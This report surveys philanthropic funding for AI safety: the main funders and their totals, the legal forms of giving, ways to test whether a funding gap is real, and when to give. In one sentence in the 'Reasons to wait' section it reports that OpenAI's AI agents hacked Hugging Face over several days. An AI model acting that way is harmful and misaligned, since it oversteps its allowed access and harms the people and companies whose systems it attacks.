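# Philanthropic funding for AI safety: finding and closing the gaps

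## Who funds AI safety, and how much they give

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such harms include people using AI systems to make weapons and AI systems acting in ways that nobody can correct. The work includes technical research, testing AI models, computer security, policy, and training people for jobs in these areas. AI companies and governments do some of it, and much of the rest depends on philanthropy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, most of the organisations on the careers nonprofit's job board run largely on grants, as does 80,000 Hours itself.

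AI safety has few donors, and most of them made their fortunes in technology. Their giving grew so fast in 2026 that an estimate from a year earlier is of little use. A donor who is thinking of joining them usually wants to find a funding gap, meaning useful work that would happen if money were available and that no one else is going to pay for. It is hard to judge whether someone else will pay for the work without knowing who is already giving, what they fund and how far to trust the published totals.

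### What the money buys

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its largest AI safety grant so far, announced in July 2026, is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution does technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

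Testing and measurement cost less, but grants for them can still be large. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, gives the example of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress and builds benchmarks (fixed sets of problems used to compare AI models). Two of the funder's grantmakers, the staff who find, investigate and recommend grants, recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years. That is more than double Coefficient Giving's support over the previous four years, and part of it will pay for new programmes on the economics of AI.

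Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a typical call for proposals for policy work. Astralis and another funder, Macroscopic, offered about $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help keep AI development safe, for instance by evaluating models independently or checking that the great powers keep to an agreement. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million.

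The training example is BlueDot Impact, which has taught people about AI safety since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave it $25.6 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund. The money is general support for three years, so BlueDot may spend it on anything within its mission.

Grant funding can grow faster than the number of people it supports. Coefficient Giving says it encourages its strongest grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries that can compete for top talent, both of which raise the cost per researcher.

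### The legal forms of giving

The money passes through several kinds of organisation. They differ in how quickly they have to spend and in how much outsiders can see.

A private foundation, such as Good Ventures, is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company and spends it mainly on grants to others. The donor gets a tax deduction for contributing, and US law then requires most such foundations to pay out at least roughly 5 per cent of the value of their investments each year. A foundation with $1 billion invested must distribute at least about $50 million, including the reasonable costs of running its grantmaking, or owe a penalty tax.

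A public charity gets its money from many donors, from government or from fees. Research nonprofits and training programmes in the United States are usually public charities. They do not have to pay out a minimum amount each year, and US donors can deduct gifts to them up to a larger share of income than gifts to a private foundation.

Gifts to a donor-advised fund get the same tax treatment as other gifts to a public charity, because the account sits inside one. The donor gives irrevocably, takes the deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The charity owns the money but nearly always follows the recommendations. No payout rule applies to the individual account, so money can stay there for years after the deduction. A private foundation can count a transfer into a donor-advised fund toward its 5 per cent payout requirement. These accounts also make the field's funding harder to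 measure, because the host charity publishes its grants without naming the account behind each one.

Two further terms describe who decides on grants, whatever the legal form. In a pooled fund, one team decides how to grant money from several donors. Astralis works mainly this way. Its fund Shared Horizons has more than a dozen donors in several countries, and no single donor dominates. A donor advisor recommends grants, and the donor makes the final decision. Longview Philanthropy does this for people who give at least $1 million a year, and it also runs private pooled funds open to donors giving more than $100,000.

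Few organisations have only one role. Coefficient Giving mainly spends one couple's money, but it also seeks other donors who give more than $250,000 a year, according to Manifund. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving appointed a managing director to expand its advisory practice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a virtual fund. It runs an evaluation process called the S-process, and its donors then pay for the resulting grants.

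### From $9 million to more than $1 billion

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated that the AI safety field spent about $9 million a year. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. The wide range suggests that this spending was poorly tracked.

Coefficient Giving alone now commits far more than that. It reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other ways of bringing people into the field). In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, after committing $352 million in August. It counts its biosecurity grants separately.

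These figures are commitments, not money already spent. The $68 million for Epoch AI covers three years, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical research laboratory, covers two. In a year with many large multi-year grants, the total committed is therefore larger than what grantees spend that year. 2026 is such a year. Coefficient Giving says it made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI and biosecurity, in 2026.

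The series also comes from the funder itself, and outsiders can check only part of it. On 1 November 2026, the public grant lists of the funder's two relevant funds showed 88 grants for the year, worth about $287 million in total, which is less than a third of the expected $1 billion. Manifund found that the lists omitted the Resolution grant, the Redwood Research grant and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Late publication seems the most likely explanation, since older grants keep appearing in the lists months afterwards.

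### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

The table in Manifund's edition of 1 November 2026 is the most complete comparison across funders. For organisations that also work on other causes, the table is meant to count only the AI safety part.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Facebook, Asana) | 409 | 1,000 |
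| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in the AI company OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises, and its own funds | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Not stated; it also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn (Skype); Moskovitz as well from 2026 | 35 | 64 |
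| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors, not named | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt (Google) | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and other funders | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | no figure | about 10 |
| Manifund | Donors who use its platform | 6 | 8 |
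| Transformative AI Fund | A seed grant from its predecessor, and donors | 1.2 | 4 |
| Sum of the rows | | about 566 | about 1,850 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from about 72 per cent to 54 per cent, while the other twelve funders' combined total rises from $157 million to about $850 million. Most of the $1.29 billion increase comes from older funders. Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic and SFF all trace their origins to 2019 or earlier, and together they account for about $830 million of it. The largest new entrant is the OpenAI Foundation. Excluding it from the total, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be about 62 per cent.

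The 2025 total is certainly too low, because it includes no figure for Astralis or the GTR AI Safety Fund, and both were active before 2026. Astralis reported raising and deploying more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and GTR's parent foundation has supported groups such as Apollo Research since 2023. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from better recording.

Much of the 2026 column is based on plans. Manifund based its OpenAI Foundation figure on a June 2026 statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, and estimated the rest. The foundation had not published a list of those grants by 1 November. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down, and its later statements say only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across all its focus areas,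 which include animal welfare, so its figure is an upper limit for AI safety. Astralis's $100 million is a target from a job advertisement, which said the foundation had mobilised more than $60 million by August. These four rows add up to $650 million, a little over a third of the 2026 total.

Several smaller rows are also estimates. Manifund projected its own figure and BlueDot's from what each had given by 1 November. It got the GTR figure by spreading a €50 million pledge over the three to seven years Beckers allowed for it, so the annual amount could be anywhere from €7 million to €17 million. SFF's $64 million is more reliable because SFF has published the recommendations from its main 2026 round, but the figure omits three themed rounds worth $6 million to $12 million in total. These errors partly cancel out and are small compared with the uncertainty in the four large rows.

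Some money also appears twice in the 2026 sum. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund, put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. The known overlaps come to at most about $16 million, if all of BlueDot's row is double counting. That is less than 1 per cent of the 2026 sum, which supports Manifund's judgement that such overlaps do not change the overall picture. Outsiders cannot tell whether a Longview client's gift also went through one of the pooled funds.

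Several rows share the same few donors, which matters more to an applicant than double counting does. Moskovitz is providing $29.0 million of SFF's main round and Tallinn $34.1 million, and both also fund Lightcone Commons. An organisation that Coefficient Giving turns down may find different evaluators at SFF, but much of SFF's money still comes from the same donor, Moskovitz.

The dollar totals also don't show how much these funders differ in the number and size of their grants. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's two funds listed 232 grants, which averaged about $1.8 million. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, almost all of them that year, and they averaged about $7,000. Its row is less than 1 per cent of the table's total, but it may be the most important funder for someone who wants a few thousand dollars to try out a project.

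### Why Coefficient Giving has two totals for 2025

Coefficient Giving says in its post that it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Manifund's table shows $409 million for the same year, which is also correct but calculated differently. Manifund added the totals from two public lists: $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund.

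The Navigating Transformative AI Fund also pays for governance and policy work, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, but Coefficient Giving's description of the $351 million does not mention policy. The second fund covers catastrophic risks in general, so some of its $85 million may have little to do with AI.

Coefficient Giving's own count of $351 million is larger than the $324.3 million publicly listed for the first fund, despite its narrower scope, probably because it includes grants that Coefficient Giving has not published. The public lists also change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants.

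The series of $168 million, $351 million and more than $1 billion is the better guide to growth over time, because one organisation applied one definition throughout. The $409 million figure is more useful for comparison with other funders, whose totals usually include policy work. The table compares $409 million with the expected $1 billion, which mixes the two approaches slightly. If the $1 billion excludes policy grants, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is higher than 54 per cent.

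### A narrow base

Critics have noted that AI safety has few funders. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said public distrust of AI was manufactured. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. The funders' own figures show that the money comes from a few donors, but not that it created the distrust. Testing that claim would require data on what people believed before and after the spending.

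Concentration is also a financial risk, because the funders' fortunes may rise and fall together. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, though he gives no figures for their holdings. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is a share of an AI company. The next large source of funding would have the same exposure. The founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's stock market debut according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about sixty times the table's total for 2026, although nobody knows yet how much of it will go to AI safety.

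### Money outside the table

The table covers funders that mainly fund AI safety or have a sizeable programme for it. It leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and most government money. Manifund mentions other omissions, including computing power that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised to British AI safety and security research over five years and values at $250 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025. Funders also do not always give what they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety, but it seems not to have given the money, and the statement is no longer on its website.

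Other omissions depend on how one defines AI safety. Humanity AI is a coalition of funders with $500 million for the social and political response to AI. It does not fund alignment research, according to Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M*, which is not a strong source because it is a blog post from a vendor that serves grant seekers. Counting all of the coalition's money as AI safety funding would make the field look much richer without giving alignment labs any more funding to apply for.

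### Looking up individual grants

The main tool for finding out how much an organisation has already raised is Trace, a free database of individual grants that Manifund launched in August 2026. At launch it listed more than 4,500 AI safety grants from over 700 funders, worth $2.8 billion in total, according to *Announcing Trace*. By 1 November it listed 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion. Much of that increase may be older grants that Manifund had only just added, so it is a poor measure of how much donors gave in those months.

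Trace combines funders' own grant lists, US tax filings, disclosures by recipients and an older volunteer database whose creator warns that nobody has fully vetted it. AI software assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund cautions that these may be wrong. Any errors would affect totals for AI safety, since the database also includes grants for animal welfare and other causes. Where a funder reports nothing, Manifund enters its best guess for the whole organisation and marks it as an estimate.

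Trace lists $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund over its lifetime, but individual grants account for only 9 per cent of that, and the rest relies on such guesses. For 2026, Trace estimates $25 million, while Manifund's bulletin puts the figure at $40 million, based on private communications. A donor can therefore use Trace to confirm that an organisation has received a grant, but if a search finds nothing, the donor still has to ask whether the organisation has money from a funder that does not publish its grants.

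## How to tell whether a funding gap is real

Grant records show what an organisation has received, but a donor also needs to know what more money would change. People who say that AI safety lacks money usually rely on an economic argument about the whole of society, a comparison with another cause, or one organisation's budget. Of these, only a budget comes close to showing what the next dollar would do, and it still needs checking.

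### Why companies and governments underpay

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from people who haven't paid. Companies supply too little of such goods because they can't charge everyone who benefits. National governments often provide them instead, as they do with armies. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, pointed out that this solution fails when the benefits cross borders, because there is no world government to make every country contribute.

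Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, developed the argument in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). A country that pays for AI safeguards bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. The problem is worse because a company that builds a more capable model keeps much of the profit but would bear only a fraction of the damage from a catastrophe. If it invents a better safeguard, its rivals benefit too. Future generations have the most to lose, but they cannot vote or buy anything. Leigh adds that politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster.

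How well the public-goods idea fits AI is still open to debate. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) used climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether the framework is useful. Some safety work clearly pays for itself, because a company wins customers when its models follow instructions reliably and protects its property when it prevents their theft. The public-goods argument is stronger for independent testing, or for research that mainly helps competitors and the public. It gives donors a reason to look there first, but it can't show that a particular testing group is short of money.

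### One estimate of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tried to calculate how much a whole society should spend. He started from the value that US government agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per head.

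His main case, in a draft of March 2025, rests on these assumptions:

- AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption today, or about 120 times after ten years of ageing and discounting.
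- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

From these, Jones calculated that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. He then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, the figure Leigh quotes as Jones's baseline. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

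However, the numbers in the draft seem inconsistent. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 per cent of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The calculation appears to include ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year in the cost. If it included ten years in both, the first dollars spent would each return about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend in the main case would be zero.

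That result does not rule out spending, because it depends heavily on the size of the risk. In a survey Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent, with everything else unchanged, the first dollars spent would return about $2 each. Giving weight to future generations would also raise the return. According to the summary of Jones's published chapter, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is still justified in most of the scenarios considered.

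Using a different method, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also reached a high figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They found that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year, even at the lowest risk estimates they took from AI experts. But this assumes that the payment removes the risk entirely, which no funder can achieve.

One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion, more than 150 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. If Jones's conclusion is even roughly right, philanthropy could grow many times over without reaching the justified total. But that is mostly a case for public spending. Jones assumed rather than measured how well money reduces risk, so his estimate can't help a funder choose between two research groups or decide whether either could use another $1 million.

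### The comparison with climate philanthropy

Coefficient Giving made a simpler argument in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025). It estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023 was about $9 billion to $15 billion, some 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. ClimateWorks' *Climate Giving Surges 20% in 2023, Outpaces Growth in Global Philanthropy* (2024) gives a similar climate figure of $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion.

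The ratio implies that donors gave between $450 million and $750 million to AI safety and security in 2024. That is surprisingly high, because Manifund's table totals only about $566 million for 2025, when Coefficient Giving more than doubled its own commitments. Coefficient Giving may have used a broader definition or allowed for unrecorded gifts. Either way, the comparison probably did not exaggerate the difference at the time.

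The 20-to-1 ratio of climate giving to AI safety giving is now out of date. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) puts climate giving in 2024 at $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion, about six to ten times the $1.85 billion that AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. The true ratio for 2026 may be a little higher, because ClimateWorks sees early signs that climate giving held steady or grew in 2025. A ratio of 20 would require climate donors to give about $37 billion.

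Even an up-to-date ratio is little help in judging how much good the next dollar would do. Two causes don't need equal sums just because both are serious. Climate donors are trying to influence an energy transition in which the world invested $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025 (Menon and Dooley, 2026, *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*). It is hard to say what the equivalent for AI would be. A large total also doesn't mean that money is easy to spend well. Menon, a vice-president at ClimateWorks, says that foundations wanting to fund climate work in Africa, Asia and Latin America find few organisations ready for grants. These foundations also lack staff who can vet applicants in unfamiliar countries, and they worry about how much money local groups can absorb. AI safety funders describe much the same difficulties with far smaller budgets.

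In the same post, Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety. This claim is more useful because it is at least about the next dollar. But Coefficient Giving did not publish the calculation there, it was recruiting donors to advise, and it wrote before the growth of 2026. A donor who hears the claim today should ask for a current estimate and the grants behind it.

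### Four kinds of gap

The most familiar kind of gap is too little money overall, so that good projects go unfunded because the funders who like them have nothing left to give. The evidence for this in 2026 is weaker for large organisations than for small projects. SFF recommended $63 million in its main round after estimating $14 million to $28 million, and Coefficient Giving says staff time limits it more than anything else. Small applicants had a harder time at grantmaking.ai, a new programme run by Manifund with $1 million to give away. According to Manifund, it received 581 applications and reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33 projects. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing in that round. Funding 58 more at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million, and some of them may since have found money elsewhere.

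Other work stays unfunded because the main funder will not back it, however much money it has. Coefficient Giving says, for example, that some conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. It also says these limits have shifted over time, so a donor needs to ask what they are now. The law also bars US charities, including private foundations, from funding election campaigns, so that money has to come from elsewhere.

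A large funder may refuse work because it thinks the work is bad, so a refusal does not prove there is a gap. In 2026 the company that runs SFF's grant process did not forward some grants that SFF's evaluators had recommended. It has also said it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Before stepping in, a donor should find out whether the earlier funder objected to the work's quality, likely effects or politics.

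Some organisations could get enough money from one funder but need it from several. Coefficient Giving gives policy groups as an example. A right-of-centre group is more credible with right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many research organisations also don't want a single donor to provide most of their income. Such a limit can work like a matching offer, because each dollar from other donors lets the main funder give another. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, has a broader base of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its main supporters in 2025. However, donors need to check where each funder's money comes from, since Moskovitz now backs both Coefficient Giving and SFF.

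The last kind of gap opens when money is needed sooner than funders can decide. A researcher may be free to join only this month, or officials may want advice before a vote. SFF closed applications for its 2026 main round in April and published its recommendations at the end of September. Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on its open call for training programmes and similar work, and the Transformative AI Fund normally takes six to eight weeks.

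Funders have become faster, at least on small requests. BlueDot decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average. The Falcon Fund, a $500,000 programme on Manifund, aims to decide in a week on grants that are mostly between $25,000 and $150,000. Large funders can also move quickly when they choose to. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. An organisation is still likely to struggle if it needs several hundred thousand dollars within a month and no large funder already knows it.

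### Is the shortage money or grantmakers?

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, thinks the main shortage is of grantmakers. He argued this in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post advertising jobs at the funder. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, as grants and investments, but that very few people could find and vet projects for them.

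He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one person fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. The funder often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned, and it had just extended its deadline because too few people had applied.

Coefficient Giving assesses proposals, renews grants and helps create new organisations. Creating an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar granted, because staff have to work out what is missing, recruit a founder and help that person get started. The funder was moving toward this work and had closed a call for proposals to free up staff.

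Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF, replied on 17 May. He said he could immediately name five organisations that could each do some good with an extra $10 million, even by Coefficient Giving's standards. His examples were Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study or test the behaviour of AI systems; MATS, which trains researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He offered the list as a proof of concept and said he had not thought it through.

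Alexander also saw a contradiction between the two funders. SFF hires people for a month or two, often without years of grantmaking experience, to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. If that works, he argued, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same. If grantmaking is too hard for temporary evaluators, SFF may be doing harm and should stop. He could not see how SFF could be useful while Coefficient Giving was urgently seeking staff and these five organisations still lacked money.

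Muehlhauser would not discuss the five individually. He gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving admires might still have a gap:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard for a grant.
- Its room for more funding, meaning what it could still spend well beyond the income it already expects, has grown since its last grant, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
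- It is waiting for Coefficient Giving to consider a renewal or an expansion, and no one is free to do it soon.

He added that outside information can be out of date, because Coefficient Giving may have just approved a large grant that few people know about. He said that Coefficient Giving already supported many of SFF's grantees, and that he knew things about some of the others that made him doubtful. He thought SFF mostly responds to applications, whereas his team would spend most of its new staff time on strategy and creating organisations. He also disagreed that every new grantmaker needs years of experience, and named four colleagues his team had hired early in their careers.

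Alexander's list makes it plausible that someone could give away $50 million without a long search, if the only test is that the money does some good. It doesn't show that those grants would do more good than the alternatives. He gave no budgets, and another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five on his list, most of them within the past year.

Muehlhauser's reasons are believable, but outsiders cannot tell which apply to a given organisation, and they lead a donor to different decisions. If a group needs more funders, a new donor can fill a gap that Coefficient Giving cannot. If Coefficient Giving thinks the extra work falls below its standard, the donor has to decide whether that judgement is right. If the group is only waiting in a queue, an early gift may save it months, but may also replace money Coefficient Giving would have given later. If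 a large grant has just gone through, there may be no gap.

Later events gave each of them some support. Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations, required fewer approvals and gave much more, which suggests that slow procedures had been part of the problem. But in September it still named staff time as its main limit. SFF's 2026 main round relied on 12 part-time evaluators, so temporary staff can direct tens of millions of dollars, although it is too early to know how good those grants were. Muehlhauser's case is strongest for organisations that do not exist yet. A donor does not have to wait for Coefficient Giving to hire before funding an established group that can show what it would do with more money.

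### The shortage of founders

Even a fully staffed funder needs someone to run each new project. Muehlhauser mentioned several projects he wanted to see, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, better technology for checking that parties keep to agreements, and more specialist auditors. In a footnote, he called founders another bottleneck but argued that grantmakers can find more by spending time searching, including outside their own networks. Four months later, Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

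The evidence for this shortage is thin. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, only a few dozen people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, and the field struggles to hire more. The paper found only anecdotes about difficult searches for founders and leaders, and no systematic data on whether they are scarce.

Funders may have caused some of the problem. According to *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), grantmakers have held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes on purpose. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, argues in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that more people will start organisations if they can count on early money, because for most people it means giving up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. It adds that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot goes ahead. The argument is plausible, though EA Funds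 had an interest in making it because it was raising money for such grants.

A funding gap is real if a particular person would start the project once the money arrived. An idea for a useful organisation is not yet a funding gap if nobody has agreed to lead it. If a suitable person would leave their job once a year's salary was certain, a modest grant could fill the gap. Counting new organisations doesn't show how often a grant makes this difference. For example, BlueDot reports that the 50 people who have gone through its week-long founder programme have raised more than $10 million from outside funders, but some of them might have raised it without the programme.

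### Checking a stated gap: Forethought

Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how society should handle the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), published late that year, is an unusually clear request for money. The baseline budget for 2026 is $4.1 million, which pays for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, and the expansion budget is $5.1 million, which pays for 16.02. Forethought requested $3.9 million, but a donor should ask some further questions before treating that figure as the funding gap.

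**How much of the money would change what Forethought does?** Forethought already had enough for its baseline budget until mid-December 2026. Of the $3.9 million, $2.4 million would only extend that baseline to June 2027. The other $1.5 million would pay for growth. Of that, $1 million is the difference between the two budgets for 2026, and the rest presumably funds the larger team through the first half of 2027. A donor who mainly wants to pay for additional research should therefore use $1.5 million as a first estimate of the gap. The $2.4 million could still be valuable, since researchers may leave an organisation that cannot promise them a job next year, but Forethought had about a year to raise it.

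**Who would pay if this donor did not?** Forethought said that both Longview and Coefficient Giving had evaluated it and were recommending it to donors. Their recommendations are evidence of quality, but they also make it more likely that someone else would fill the gap. The donor should ask both advisors how much they expect their other clients to give. It would also help to know why Coefficient Giving had not covered the whole amount itself. An outside gift would be worth more if Forethought needed a broader base of donors than if Coefficient Giving had doubts about the expansion.

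**Are there people to hire?** Forethought was hiring and said the applicants were strong. It expected to hire at least three researchers, and perhaps more if it had the money. Its baseline and expansion budgets differ by about three full-time posts. If the baseline includes those three researchers, Forethought would need about three more good candidates to use the expansion money. If it doesn't, the hires Forethought expected to make may depend on the donation.

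**What would a smaller gift buy?** The extra $1 million for 2026 comes to about $324,000 for each additional full-time post, close to the baseline average of $317,000. But Forethought also wanted to spend new money on fellowships, events and grants to others. A donor considering $300,000 should ask whether the gift would pay for another researcher or one of these activities, and what Forethought would cut first if it raised only half its target.

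**Is the figure still current?** By November 2026 the budget year was nearly over. Forethought might have closed some of the gap and hired more or fewer people than planned. A donor reading the request then would need Forethought's current bank balance, the grants promised but not yet paid, and a 2027 budget.

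## When to give

A donor who has found a real funding gap can fill it now or invest the money and fill another gap later. In late 2026, the choice depends heavily on how much and how soon Anthropic's founders and staff will give to AI safety after the company's stock market listing in November.

### Reasons to give soon

Safety research helps most if researchers finish it before companies release the systems it concerns. Coefficient Giving cited this as one of its main reasons for increasing its grants so quickly. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking thinks that transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within the next few years. If that is right, a three-year research programme that starts in 2029 could finish too late to matter. But Coefficient Giving is uncertain about the date and thinks most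 of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes longer to arrive.

Organisations also need time to turn money into work. A group that wants to grow from 10 people to 40 has to find candidates, wait for them to leave their jobs, and train some of them to manage the rest. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for it. It says money received today is worth more than money received in two years, but doesn't estimate how much more.

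Jeff Kaufman, a donor who usually gives away half his income, made a similar argument with numbers in December 2025. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000 to add. If the donor splits the gift evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If the donor gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. Giving the second $100,000 a year early raises this year's income by 9 per cent and lowers next year's by only 1 per cent, and the charity can probably do more with the steadier income.

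This argument holds even if AI advances slowly, as long as other donors later give much more to the same charity. Kaufman was relying on Anthropic's staff to do that, but he recognised that the company might fail or that its staff might prefer other causes. The company has since listed successfully, but its staff may still prefer other causes.

### Reasons to wait

The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give more away later. Interest partly compensates people for waiting, because most would rather have money now than in ten years. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live does not mind waiting, so earns that compensation without making a sacrifice. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, a fund doubles in about 14 years and can then do twice as much, if good opportunities still cost the same.

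That condition may not hold for AI safety. If the safety of advanced AI is largely determined in the next ten years, money saved until 2060 will be available only after the important decisions have been made. Patient donors save so they can give when money does the most good, and that reason for waiting doesn't apply if the best time is now.

A donor can also learn by waiting. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. A donor who had committed every dollar in 2025 would have had nothing left to fund work prompted by the incident. This is a good reason to keep some money in reserve but a weak one to keep all of it, because a donor also learns by making grants and seeing what happens.

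The shortage of grantmakers is also a reason to wait, but mainly for large donors. Someone with $500 million may have to fund weaker projects to spend it all within a year, while someone with $50,000 can support one good project without taking much of a grantmaker's time.

Donors who wait may never give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". People's priorities change, and a fortune held for later can go to heirs or to other causes. A donor who plans to wait should weigh this risk against the benefits of waiting, even if it feels remote.

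### What Anthropic's listing could bring

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Four sources of charitable money depend on those shares.

| Source | Value at $83 a share ($ billion) | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | 112 | Seven founders, each separately |
| Public Benefit Fund | about 70 | Anthropic |
| Employees' pledges | about 20 | Each employee |
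| Company match of employees' gifts | about 46 | Anthropic, following employees' gifts |
| Total | about 248 | |

The total is about 17 per cent of the company's value. Anthropic's own figure is roughly 20 per cent of its shares, which it said would go to the "public good", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

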